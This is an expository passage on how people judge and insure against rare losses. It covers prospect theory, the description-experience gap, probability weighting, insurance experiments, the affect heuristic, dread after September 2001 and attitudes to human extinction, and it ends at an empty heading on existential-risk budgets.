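When the chance of a flood is 50%, prospect theory predicts that the household will turn down insurance priced at its expected loss. Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern in 25 graduate students who compared gambles with a series of sure amounts. When the chance of a loss was at least 50%, 87% of their choices were risk seeking. When it was 10% or less, 80% were risk averse. Gains produced the opposite pattern, so the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

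This experiment can barely support an estimate for the household's 1% risk. Tversky and Kahneman thought their formula fitted well for probabilities between 5% and 95%. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain. The formula gives about $5 and $10. Scaled up to the household's loss, the students' answers would mean premiums of $2,700 and $6,300. The students also received $25 whatever they chose, and the household could lose 450 times the largest amount they considered.

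### When nobody states the odds

The students read the probability of every outcome. People seldom have that information in daily life. Many who live beside a river, for example, know its floods mainly from their years living there. In the early 2000s, psychologists began to compare choices based on stated odds with choices based on experience.

Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003) had participants choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each press paid out an amount drawn at random from that button's hidden distribution, so participants had to learn the odds while their money was at stake. In the version Ralph Hertwig and colleagues introduced in 2004, participants could press both buttons as often as they liked without gaining or losing anything, and then made one choice that counted. The table shows how many people chose the gamble in that study.

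| Choice | Odds stated | After sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a certain loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |

The second row is a small insurance decision, in which the certain loss of 3 works like a premium set slightly below the expected loss of 3.2. Of those who read the odds, 64% paid it, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. In the last two rows, the rare event is the 20% chance of getting nothing or losing nothing, and again it seems to matter less to people who have sampled. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

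Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), combined 80 data sets that used free sampling followed by one choice. These covered about 45,000 decisions from experience by 4,400 people and about 31,000 decisions from stated odds by 2,208 people. The size of the gap between the two kinds of decision depends on the measure. Choices consistent with giving a rare event too little weight were 9.7 percentage points more common after sampling than when the odds were stated. Prospect theory, with its 1992 estimates, correctly predicted 13.4 percentage points fewer choices after sampling.

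These averages combine types of problem with very different results. When one option was a sure thing, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap was about 7.5 points, and on the first measure there was almost none. Wulff and colleagues suggest that two risky options may each contain a rare event, so the effects can cancel out. Buying full insurance means choosing a certain loss over a risky one, so the 20-point gap is the better guide to the household's decision. However, researchers in this field count events with probabilities of up to 20% as rare, and their participants had only small sums at stake.

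### Why sampled disasters count for less

The simplest explanation is that people draw too few samples to see the rare event. The median participant in the meta-analysis drew 20 times, or 14 times when one option was certain. Even if all 20 draws come from the risky option, the chance of never seeing a 1% event is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Another 17% of people will see it once, making it look like a 5% event. The event's frequency is accurate when averaged across everyone's samples, even though most samples contain no disaster. In 36% of the trials in which participants chose how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome.

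Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this could account for the original result. They replaced the true probabilities in the 2004 data with the frequencies that participants had actually seen, and found that prospect theory's usual curve then explained the choices fairly well. On this view, people still overweight small probabilities, but they apply the weighting to an observed frequency that is lower than the true probability, and often zero. Their behaviour may therefore not be a bias, because someone who has never seen a loss, and has not heard that one is possible, lacks information and may be correctly weighting what they do know.

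Participants may be averaging the amounts they have seen from each button and choosing the button with the higher average, without weighting probabilities at all. This rule fitted 66% of choices when their samples included every possible outcome and 89% when an outcome was missing. By comparison, of the choices made from stated odds, 55% were for the option with the higher expected value. A household that averaged its losses this way after 20 years without a flood would calculate an average flood loss of zero and pay nothing for insurance.

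The gap also appears when people have plenty of information, so small samples cannot fully explain it. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews experiments in which participants chose 100 times and saw after each choice what both options had paid. Rare events still had too little influence on their choices. Participants may have relied on only a few of the outcomes they had seen. In a competition to predict choices of this kind, all the leading models of decisions from experience assumed that people recall about five past outcomes of each option and tend to choose the option with the better recalled outcomes. An event with a 1% chance of occurring is missing from five randomly recalled outcomes 95% of the time.

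Recent outcomes may also count for more than earlier ones. Studies had disagreed about this, and Wulff and colleagues found a likely reason. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, the later draws predicted their choices 4 to 8 percentage points better than the earlier draws. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, the order made no difference. People who control their own sampling may stop once a run of draws has convinced them which option to choose. Fading memory explains the result poorly, because the fixed samples were often longer and should have shown a stronger effect. Wulff and colleagues note that stopping in this way cannot by itself make people underweight rare events.

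A sample also leaves people less certain than a stated probability does, even when the success rate in the sample equals the stated probability. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2022) gives the example of a manager whose old product reliably earns $2 million. The manager has seen five launches of a new product, of which one earned $12 million and four earned nothing. If someone told the manager that the chance of success was exactly 20%, the new product would have the higher expected value, at $2.4 million. But five launches leave the true success rate uncertain. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 26% chance that the true rate is below one in six, in which case the old product would have the higher expected value.

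To measure this effect, Klingebiel and Zhu ran two experiments, one with 214 students and one with 299 online workers. Some participants drew samples, some read a record of samples that others had drawn, and some read the same frequencies as exact probabilities. About a third of the gap between those who drew samples and those who read probabilities also appeared between those who read records and those who read probabilities, so it came from having to infer the odds. The rest was between those who drew samples and those who read records, but that part was too small to be statistically clear by itself. The estimates of δ were 0.78 for stated probabilities, 0.94 for written samples and 1.22 for experienced ones. A δ above 1 means that people give rare events too little weight. The error ranges of these estimates overlap.

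Uncertainty about the odds can also be a reason for more caution. Suppose a household starts by assuming that every yearly chance of flooding from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and then sees 20 dry years. It should still think there is an 81% chance that the true figure is above 1%. The starting assumption is much too pessimistic for a real river, but being unsure of the odds still does not justify treating a flood as impossible because none has happened yet.

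### What remains when the samples match

The gap remains when people see rare events about as often as their true probabilities imply, which suggests that missing information is not the only cause. Wulff and colleagues list 11 comparisons in which experimenters had reduced or removed sampling error, for example by requiring 100 draws. The gap still averaged 14.8 points, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. They also examined the trials in their own data in which the observed frequency happened to be within a tenth of the true probability. People still chose differently in five of the six problems with enough trials to examine. In *Beware of black swans* (2014), de Palma, Abdellaoui and 11 colleagues from several disciplines also report that a robust gap remains without sampling error.

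The evidence is less clear on whether people underweight rare events they have sampled. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and three found overweighting that was weaker than with stated odds. One found almost no distortion, and two were inconclusive. There could be a gap between people who sample outcomes and people who are told the odds even if both groups give rare events too much weight.

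Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested several explanations in one experiment with 198 people. One group read the percentage of each colour in a deck of cards. A second group turned over all 40 cards, knew they had seen the whole deck, and had an on-screen record of the cards when they chose. Other groups did the same without the record, or without knowing that they had seen every card. The last group saw only 18 cards, so their samples could not match the true odds.

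Overall, choices that fitted overweighting were 9.35 points more common in the group that read the odds. Of the causes the experiment could isolate, only samples in which the rare colour came up too seldom clearly affected these choices. People overweighted rare events in every group that saw the full deck, much as prospect theory predicts. A closer analysis found a smaller gap between people who read the odds and people who had seen the full deck but had no record of it, so memory may play some part. The experiment is weaker evidence about losses because all the gambles offered prizes or nothing.

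Most of these studies give each person either stated odds or a sample of outcomes. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, had participants choose between an option they read about and one they sampled. In a first experiment with 246 people, choices were consistent with overweighting the rarest event 47% of the time when it belonged to the described option and 46% when it belonged to the sampled one. In a later experiment the gap was slightly reversed, at 51% for the described option and 54% for the sampled one with all participants included. The difference between reading and sampling may therefore depend partly on people using only one source of information at a time.

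A household usually has both kinds of information about the same risk, such as a flood map that gives the odds and a long run of dry years. Hertwig and Erev cite an experiment closer to this situation, in which people who had both stated odds and experience still chose differently from people who had only the stated odds. Publishing accurate odds may therefore not be enough to make people act on them once they have lived with a risk for a while.

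### Chances close to zero

Prospect theory's formula has a different problem with the rarest disasters, even when people read the odds. When p is very small, w(p) is close to p^0.69, so the ratio of weight to probability is about p^−0.31, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of 72 in a million, and the household would pay $3.55 to insure against a flood that likely, although the expected loss is 18 cents.

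The standard probability weighting functions therefore predict that, if an insurer charged ten times the expected loss, the household would refuse to pay $18,000 to cover the 1% flood but would pay $1.80 to cover the one-in-a-million flood. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows more generally that these functions imply people will insure fully against any loss that is unlikely enough, even at an unfair price. In insurance experiments, however, demand has collapsed below some probability.

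Kahneman and Tversky knew that their theory was unreliable for very small probabilities. The 1979 version had an editing stage, in which people might drop extremely unlikely outcomes before weighing the rest, and its weighting curve had gaps at both ends. The 1992 version removed that stage because it needed a continuous curve to avoid predicting that people would choose an option plainly worse than another. Tversky and Kahneman still warned that very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", but their new formula allows only overweighting.

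The composite function that al-Nowaihi and Dhami propose allows both. They start from a curve devised by the economist Drazen Prelec,

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α],

which overweights small probabilities if α is below 1 and underweights the smallest ones if α is above 1. The composite function joins three such curves. The middle one has α below 1 and behaves like the usual weighting function. The curve for the lowest probabilities has its own parameters, α₀ and β₀, with α₀ above 1, so the ratio of weight to probability falls to zero instead of rising without limit. The two curves meet at

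p = exp[−(β/β₀)^(1/(α₀ − α))].

A third curve describes how people treat almost certain events as certain. The following table compares the 1992 formula with a composite function whose parameters are invented for illustration (α = 0.77, β = 1, α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 0.093). With these parameters, the two lower curves meet at a probability of about 0.1%.

| Stated chance of a loss | Weight ÷ probability, 1992 formula | Weight ÷ probability, composite example |
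|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.4 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 | 3.7 |
| 1 in a million | 72 | 0.02 |

The two functions give similar results for the household's 1% flood, but under the composite function the household would pay less than a tenth of a cent to cover a one-in-a-million flood. This resembles the small-probability discounting that Buffon and Monton defended, except that the weight shrinks gradually as the probability falls, and the function describes what people do rather than what they should do.

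The composite function needs six parameters to achieve this realism, compared with one in the 1992 formula for losses. The theory does not determine where the weight should start to fall, so researchers have to estimate that point from behaviour, and some of the behaviour that al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite is ambiguous. They note that running red lights causes about 260,000 accidents a year in the United States, although it saves a driver a minute at most, and that only 10–20% of American motorists wore seat belts voluntarily before 1985. They infer that people ignore very small probabilities. But few drivers have read the odds of a crash, and nearly all have made thousands of journeys without one. Their behaviour could equally reflect the description-experience gap, so insurance experiments with stated odds are a better test.

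Al-Nowaihi and Dhami say there is some evidence that people respond to the smallest risks in two ways. Some ignore a loss if its probability is below a threshold, while others look mainly at how large the loss would be. They think the first group is larger. If people do differ in this way, a weighting curve fitted to the average may describe hardly anyone. Suppose nine households in ten would pay nothing to insure against the one-in-a-million flood and the tenth would pay $35. The average would be $3.50, almost exactly what the 1992 formula predicts, but no household would pay close to that amount.

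## Who insures against rare losses and who does not

Insurance is the best-studied test of whether people neglect rare disasters, because purchases show how much people will pay for protection against them. Under expected utility theory, risk-averse people should value insurance most against large, rare losses, for the same expected loss. For example, a household with $200,000 and logarithmic utility should pay up to $4,550 to cover a 1% chance of losing $180,000, but only about $1,880 to cover a 10% chance of losing $18,000. Both risks have an expected loss of $1,800, but the smaller loss would leave the household with $182,000, so each dollar lost would matter little more than usual.

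### Likely small losses and unlikely large ones

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, found the opposite pattern in the laboratory, where people bought more insurance against likely, small losses than against rare, large ones. Participants imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns, and they lost points if the ball was blue and they had not bought insurance. In one urn, one ball in 1,000 was blue and the loss was 1,000 points. In another, one in four was blue and the loss was 4 points. The premium for every urn was 1 point, equal to the expected loss.

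The researchers discussed two possible explanations. People may not protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold, much as Buffon recommended, or each further point lost may hurt less than the one before, as prospect theory also assumes. With that theory's exponent of 0.88 but no probability weighting, someone would pay at most 0.39 points to insure the first urn and 0.83 points to insure the second. The smaller hurt from each further point would explain why the second policy is more attractive, but not why anyone would pay a full point for either.

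The use of points may itself have produced the result. Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure?* reports that participants were told to finish with the fewest negative points. Losing 1,000 points could not ruin anyone, so the usual reason for insuring against a large loss did not apply.

Later experiments that used sums of money, such as John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker's in 1980, often found the reverse. Henri Loubergé and Jean-François Outreville (1994) found that people preferred to insure against rare, large losses when each question appeared separately. When the questions appeared together, 40–60% of people insured against each risk, with no clear pattern. Theil also asked about similar risks together, in a questionnaire for 118 students in Vienna, but stated each probability as a number of losses per thousand. Of the students, 60% insured against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000, and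 28% against a one-in-four chance of losing 400.

Theil then pooled four groups from these studies, 491 people in all, and concluded that the points and the urns had caused the original result. This is weak evidence, because only Slovic's group played for points and only Theil's group read the odds without urns. Any other difference between the groups could have produced the same correlations.

Experiments with real money do not agree either. Royal (2017), in *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard*, contrasts two of them. In 2009, Susan Laury and colleagues had participants earn $60 in a quiz and then decide whether to insure it against a series of possible losses. With the expected loss held constant, participants bought more insurance against the rarer losses. In an experiment by Philip Ganderton and colleagues (2000), participants experienced the risk repeatedly and insured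 more against the likelier losses. Royal suggests that the description-experience gap may explain the difference. It cannot explain the whole conflict, because Slovic and colleagues also stated the odds.

In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) told participants the odds too, and used real money. The 1,730 participants earned $5 by typing two passages of text, then chose what share of a possible loss to insure in each of 12 scenarios. They insured a larger share when the loss was more likely.

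| Experiment | Stakes | As the loss became rarer | People bought more cover against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic and colleagues | Points | Loss grew, premium stayed the same | Likely losses |
| Theil | Imagined money | Loss grew, premium stayed the same | Rare losses |
| Laury and colleagues | Up to $60 | Loss grew, premium stayed the same | Rare losses |
| Jaspersen and colleagues | Part of $5 | Loss stayed the same, premium fell | Likely losses |

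The last two results are compatible if people respond to both the size and the probability of a loss, but not enough to the price of insurance. In the experiment by Laury and colleagues, the rarer loss was also larger, which gave people a reason to insure against it. Jaspersen and colleagues varied only the probability and the price, so the more likely loss was a greater threat but cost more to insure. The result from Slovic and colleagues is the hardest to fit into this account, and it also had the least realistic stakes.

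In Royal's own experiment, people also insured less often when they kept one digital property for many years than when they owned each property for a single year. Each property was worth $30 and had a 5% or 15% yearly chance of a disaster that would destroy half or all of its value. People did not know which chance applied, but they could see a 19-year record. Real homeowners renew their policies every year, so experiments with one-off choices may overstate how many of them would buy insurance.

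The economists Howard Kunreuther and Mark Pauly also studied repeated choices in an experiment on hurricane insurance, and 63% of participants behaved consistently with expected utility theory. This test is fairly lenient because, when a policy costs more than the expected loss, it is consistent with the theory for a slightly risk-averse person to decline it and for a very risk-averse person to buy it.

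### Nothing, or far too much

Average purchases can hide large differences between people. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

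The researchers then raised the loss to $40, kept the probability at 1% and ran 50 rounds. The same split appeared and persisted. Neither group had much chance to learn from experience, because 50 rounds with a 1% chance of loss produce no losses about 60% of the time.

Someone who bids zero to avoid an expected loss of 4 cents, or even 40 cents, may not think the question worth the effort. That explanation is less convincing when the stakes are larger. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, used large sums and very small probabilities, which they stated exactly to some participants and left ambiguous for others. Many people would still pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, a smaller share of people would pay nothing, and the rest offered more.

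When the probability of a loss was ambiguous, people's worry predicted their offers for insurance much better than their estimates of the probability did. Making the ambiguous probability 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what people would pay. Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002), in *Low-probability insurance decisions*, also report that people who paid nothing differed from people who paid far too much in how worried they were, not in how likely they thought the loss was. So people who paid nothing did not necessarily think the loss was impossible.

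The standard probability weighting that al-Nowaihi and Dhami criticise fits people who overpay for insurance against rare losses, but not people who offer nothing for it. A threshold below which people ignore probabilities fits only those who offer nothing.

### Predicting who will buy

Jaspersen and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to test whether a theory could predict each person's insurance choices from measurements of that person's attitudes to risk. Participants chose insurance and also chose between pairs of lotteries. The researchers used the lottery choices to estimate how quickly each person's utility curved, how much the person distorted probabilities, how strongly the person disliked losses and whether the person had a special liking for certainty. They put these estimates into 17 models, including versions of expected utility and prospect theory, and calculated how much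 insurance each person should buy in each scenario.

All 17 models predicted the amount of insurance less accurately than random choice did. People who disliked losses more or distorted probabilities more did buy slightly more cover. But even in the model that best ranked people within a scenario, those predicted to buy 10 percentage points more cover bought only 0.8 points more on average.

The models made two main errors. First, they overestimated how strongly people respond to price. A simple expected utility model predicted more than six times the price sensitivity that participants showed. Second, they predicted that people would buy at least as much cover for rare losses as for likely ones, because insurers in the experiment added a percentage to the expected loss, which made cover for likelier losses a worse deal. On a $4 loss, a 50% markup adds 10 cents to the premium if the chance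 of loss is 5%, but 40 cents if it is 20%. People still bought more cover for the likelier losses.

People may treat an abstract gamble differently from an insurance policy, so the researchers also fitted a model to some of each person's insurance choices and used it to predict the rest. These predictions were better than those based on the lotteries, but still worse than assuming that each person would buy the average amount they had bought before.

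Even a model fitted to several of the household's insurance purchases might therefore predict poorly what the household would do if the premium or the flood risk changed.

### Cover against real disasters

Outside the laboratory, many people do not insure against rare losses. *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hurricane Harvey caused $85 billion of flood damage in the United States in 2017, and that only 17% of homeowners in the area it devastated had flood insurance. The other 83% did not necessarily make a mistake. The figure includes owners whose risk may have looked low beforehand, and it does not account for what a policy would have cost each of them.

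Royal describes a more informative comparison, within one company, by Mark Browne and colleagues (2015), who used a German insurer's data to study demand for flood cover and bicycle-theft cover. Customers had an unexplained preference for insuring their bicycles, even after the researchers allowed for the expected loss from each risk. Losing a bicycle would ruin few people, so expected utility theory recommends the reverse. The result resembles that of the original urn experiment more than those of the later ones.

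Royal also cites some indirect evidence from studies of American house prices. They found that buyers did not pay less for homes in areas with a 1-in-500 yearly chance of flooding. In areas with a 1-in-100 chance, floods in the previous decade affected prices disproportionately. Buyers may have ignored the smaller risk or never heard of it.

### Reasons for going without

One rational explanation for not insuring is that finding out about a risk takes effort. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, assume that people maximise expected utility but must spend time or endure worry to learn how likely a rare loss is. An earlier draft, *Ignoring Disaster* (2001), gives a buyer three options: ignore insurance, buy at whatever price the first insurer charges, or find out about the risk and then decide. The third is best only if its expected utility, averaged over everything the buyer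 might learn, is higher than that of the other two.

Suppose finding out would take $100 worth of a household's time, and policies cost 39% more than the expected loss, as the $2,500 policy does. With logarithmic utility, cover against a 1% flood is worth about $2,050 more than its price, while cover against a 1-in-10,000 flood is worth only $21 more. A household that is sure it faces the smaller risk should therefore ignore insurance. But if it sees even a 5% chance that its risk is 1%, finding out is worth more than $100. This explanation therefore works well for remote risks but poorly for people who live beside a river.

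It also cannot explain the zero bids in experiments that gave people the exact odds. Thinking about the figures still takes some effort, but that is a weak reason to bid nothing when the stakes are large.

Distrust may also discourage people from buying insurance. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that many people expect to be overcharged, and that a persistent sales agent adds to this suspicion because customers may conclude that the premium has to cover a large commission. They cite a Californian survey in which uninsured people who were not poor tended to overestimate the price of health insurance. The systematic review *Natural hazard insurance demand* reports that willingness to pay also depends on whether a government, a non-profit or a private company provides the cover.

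Distrust of the insurer would justify refusing the household's $2,500 policy only if the household thought that a valid claim had more than about a 43% chance of being rejected. If it put that chance at 10%, it should still pay up to about $4,060. Overestimating the price could also justify refusing, but only if the household believed that the policy cost more than $4,550.

Expecting disaster relief matters much more. If the household believed the government would pay for half of any uninsured flood damage, it would be insuring against a loss of $90,000, and the most it should pay for a policy would fall to about $1,190. Declining the $2,500 policy would then be correct. Whether this explains real behaviour depends on how many people expect such help.

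In the 1970s, Kunreuther's team interviewed 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas, half of them insured, and 1,000 in earthquake areas. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) reports that most expected no government aid at all, and most seemed not to have considered how they would recover. This counts strongly against expectations of aid as the main reason such homeowners went uninsured, though such expectations may matter more elsewhere. In a Chinese study cited by the systematic review, government aid had a large influence on demand for earthquake insurance.

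A tight budget is a good reason for some families not to insure. The calculations in this example treat $200,000 as money the household could spend, but most of it is in the house, and the $2,500 has to come out of this year's income. Still, price does not seem to be the main obstacle, because relatively few people bought US flood insurance in the early years of the programme, when the government heavily subsidised it. Many laboratory participants also bid nothing for insurance, even though they pay from money they have just received.

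That leaves neglect, which can take more than one form. *Flood insurance is a driver of population growth in European floodplains*, a simulation study, cites findings that people generally overestimate the probability of a flood and underestimate the damage, so neglect may not come from thinking that a flood is less likely than it is. In the simulation, people's estimates average 5 times the true probability and 0.8 times the true damage. A household with those beliefs would expect to lose $7,200 a year, four times the true figure, and should be eager to insure.

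People may instead have a rough idea of the probability and not use it. Kunreuther and Pauly cite an experiment in which only 22% of participants asked for any information about probabilities before making a risky managerial decision. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people have a limited "reservoir of concern" and ignore most remote threats because nobody could live productively while worrying about all of them. This fits the zero bids in the laboratory and the homeowners who had made no plans for recovering from a flood. It does not explain the very high bids, which seem to come from people who have started to worry about the threat.

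The same interviews and experiments suggested that many people think of insurance as an investment, with claims as the return. Insurance against likely losses then looks like a better buy, because it pays out more often. Slovic and colleagues cite the popularity of low-deductible policies, which pay even for minor damage, as further evidence. To people who think this way, a household that has paid $2,500 a year for 20 years without a flood has lost $50,000 on a bad investment, and cancelling the policy seems sensible.

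## Emotion, insensitivity to numbers and failure to learn

Many people who worry about a rare loss offer far more for insurance than it is worth, and many who do not worry offer nothing. Psychologists use the word "affect" for the feeling that something is good or bad, and "affect heuristic" for the habit of judging by that feeling instead of by analysis.

### Judging by feeling

Slovic argues in *Rational Actors and Rational Fools* (2000) that people rely on feelings because it is easier than weighing pros and cons. For example, people who like a technology tend to think its benefits are high and its risks low, and people who dislike it tend to think the reverse. In reality, if risk and benefit are related at all, riskier activities tend to be more useful, because societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless.

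Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the affect heuristic by telling people only about a technology's risks or only about its benefits. People who learned that the benefits were high judged the risks to be lower, although the information had no obvious bearing on risk. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risks and benefits, across three technologies. The heuristic can therefore lead people to underestimate the risks of technologies they like and overestimate the risks of those they dislike.

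Feelings also respond to some numbers more than others. Slovic asked separate groups to rate, from 0 to 20, how strongly they would support buying new airport safety equipment. The groups differed only in what they learned about the equipment's benefits.

| Expected benefit | Average support |
|---|---|
| Saves 150 lives | 10.4 |
| Saves 98% of 150 lives | 13.6 |
| Saves 95% of 150 lives | 12.9 |
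| Saves 90% of 150 lives | 11.7 |
| Saves 85% of 150 lives | 10.9 |

People told that a measure would save 98% of 150 lives supported it more than people told it would save 150 lives. Only the 98% and 95% groups differed from the 150-lives group by a statistically significant amount. Slovic argues that few people have a clear sense of whether 150 lives is a lot, but everyone can tell that 98% is nearly all. The effect disappears when people see the options side by side.

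The same explanation fits an odd result about gambles. On average, people rated a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 at 9.4 out of 20. When the gamble also carried a possible loss of five cents, the average rating rose to 14.9, apparently because $9 looks large next to five cents.

In the airport experiment, people could also learn from the percentages how well the equipment worked, whereas 150 lives could have been a small fraction of those at risk. That may make the answers more understandable, but it does not change how many people survive. The error of judging by percentages favours measures that almost eliminate a small danger over measures that modestly reduce a large one. A barrier that protects 98% of a village of 50 houses might win more support than one that protects 5% of a town of 10,000, although the first protects 49 houses and the second 500.

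### Dreaded outcomes and their odds

People may respond too little to the probability of a frightening outcome, which researchers call probability neglect. The standard demonstration is Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) report in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that participants imagined an experiment in which they might receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the possible outcome was a $20 penalty instead of a shock, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

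People in the shock experiment said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Ordinary probability weighting cannot explain such a small difference, because the 1992 version of prospect theory predicts that people will pay about 37 times as much at 99% as at 1%, whatever the outcome. The experiment does not show whether $7 is too much or $10 is too little. Each person also saw only one of the probabilities, so nobody knowingly valued the difference between them at only $3.

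Sunstein and Zeckhauser expect people to overreact when the probability is very low. They asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and described the cancer to some of them in gruesome detail.

| Cancer risk removed | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

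The gruesome description made almost no difference for the larger risk but more than tripled the payment for the smaller one. Students who read it in effect valued a life at $25 million for the larger risk and $211 million for the smaller one. But the groups whose sizes Sunstein and Zeckhauser give had only 13 to 19 students each. Students also had to choose an amount from a list whose lowest option above zero was $25. At $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10, so the list may have inflated payments for the smaller risk, though it cannot explain why the description mattered. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) also reports that people demanded the same payment to accept a shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%.

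Anger may have a similar effect to fear. In a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people read about radiation from either nuclear waste or radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements. A large difference in probability affected their reactions to radon but not to nuclear waste. Changing the source affected their reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold change in the risk did.

The evidence from replications is mixed. FORRT's public record of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, which failed. It repeated an experiment in which 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. In the original, 70% chose the kiss when either prize had only a 1% chance, compared with 35% when both were certain. Among more than 7,000 people in the replication, the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The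 replication did not test the paper's shock experiment, and other researchers have found marked differences between choices about medical treatments and choices about money. It is reasonable to believe that dread can weaken the influence of probability, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Road deaths after September 2001

The best-known claim about dread outside the laboratory concerns the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) argued that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks, and that the resulting extra road deaths outnumbered the passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. He estimated 353 extra deaths in three months, and later 1,595 in a year. Driving about 12 miles carries roughly the same risk of death as a non-stop flight from Boston to Los Angeles, so it is plausible that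 switching to driving caused extra deaths.

*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes the dispute that followed. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) confirmed that people flew less but found no significant national increase in driving or road deaths. Gigerenzer had reported that Americans drove 2.9% more in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier, but driving had been growing by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970. In the Northeast, where the attacks took place, road deaths rose significantly, although people did not drive significantly more. Police there issued more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Su and colleagues concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

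Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. After the September 11 attacks, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant from the year before, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles for the same months in the previous five years. The increase was largest in states where people had more cars or more miles of highway, and was much less related to distance from New York. Traffic deaths also rose in the states where driving increased. This pattern fits a switch from planes to cars better than it fits stress, but it does not show how many deaths the switch caused. Some people may also have avoided flying because of the new security checks rather than dread.

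Dread seems to make people avoid the feared activity, and the harm this does depends on what they do instead. After bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more and road deaths did not rise. Ayton and colleagues found that after the London bombings of July 2005, people made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than past trends predicted and cycled 10.6% more on the roads surveyed. In the second half of the year, 214 more cyclists were killed or injured than expected, an increase of 15.4%, but car casualties did not rise. Driving in central London is expensive, so frightened commuters had reason to cycle rather than drive.

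Dread may affect public spending too. Ayton and colleagues cite an estimate that extra US homeland security spending after 2001 cost $64 million to $600 million per life saved, while regulators usually accept $1 million to $10 million. Yet frightening news may distort people's views of danger less than researchers once thought. Becker (2024) reports a study at the Technical University of Munich in which deaths among people's own acquaintances mattered more to their perception of risk than media coverage did.

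### When a disaster is much larger

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing something by calculation from valuing it by feeling. People's valuations change fairly steadily with quantity when they calculate, but are relatively insensitive to it when they rely on feeling. A disaster that kills a million people may therefore feel little worse than one that kills 100,000. This leads people to do too little about the largest disasters compared with smaller ones.

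Human extinction is the extreme case. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would also remove the entire human future. In a talk, Schubert (2018) explains that Parfit expected most people to disagree and describes experiments that tested this prediction.

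Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a slightly altered version of the comparison to 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and British students. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not generally think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. More of them found it uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, or when extinction involved less direct harm to the living. Participants did find it uniquely bad if it meant losing a utopian future. The researchers conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering.

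These answers do not necessarily show a bias. The usual answer to Parfit's question is correct if only people alive now count, because the last 1% of deaths then matters far less than the first 99%. It is probably a serious mistake if people who would otherwise be born also count. The changes in the answers are more revealing, because they suggest that many people had not considered the future until something drew their attention to it.

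### Dividing a budget between existential risks

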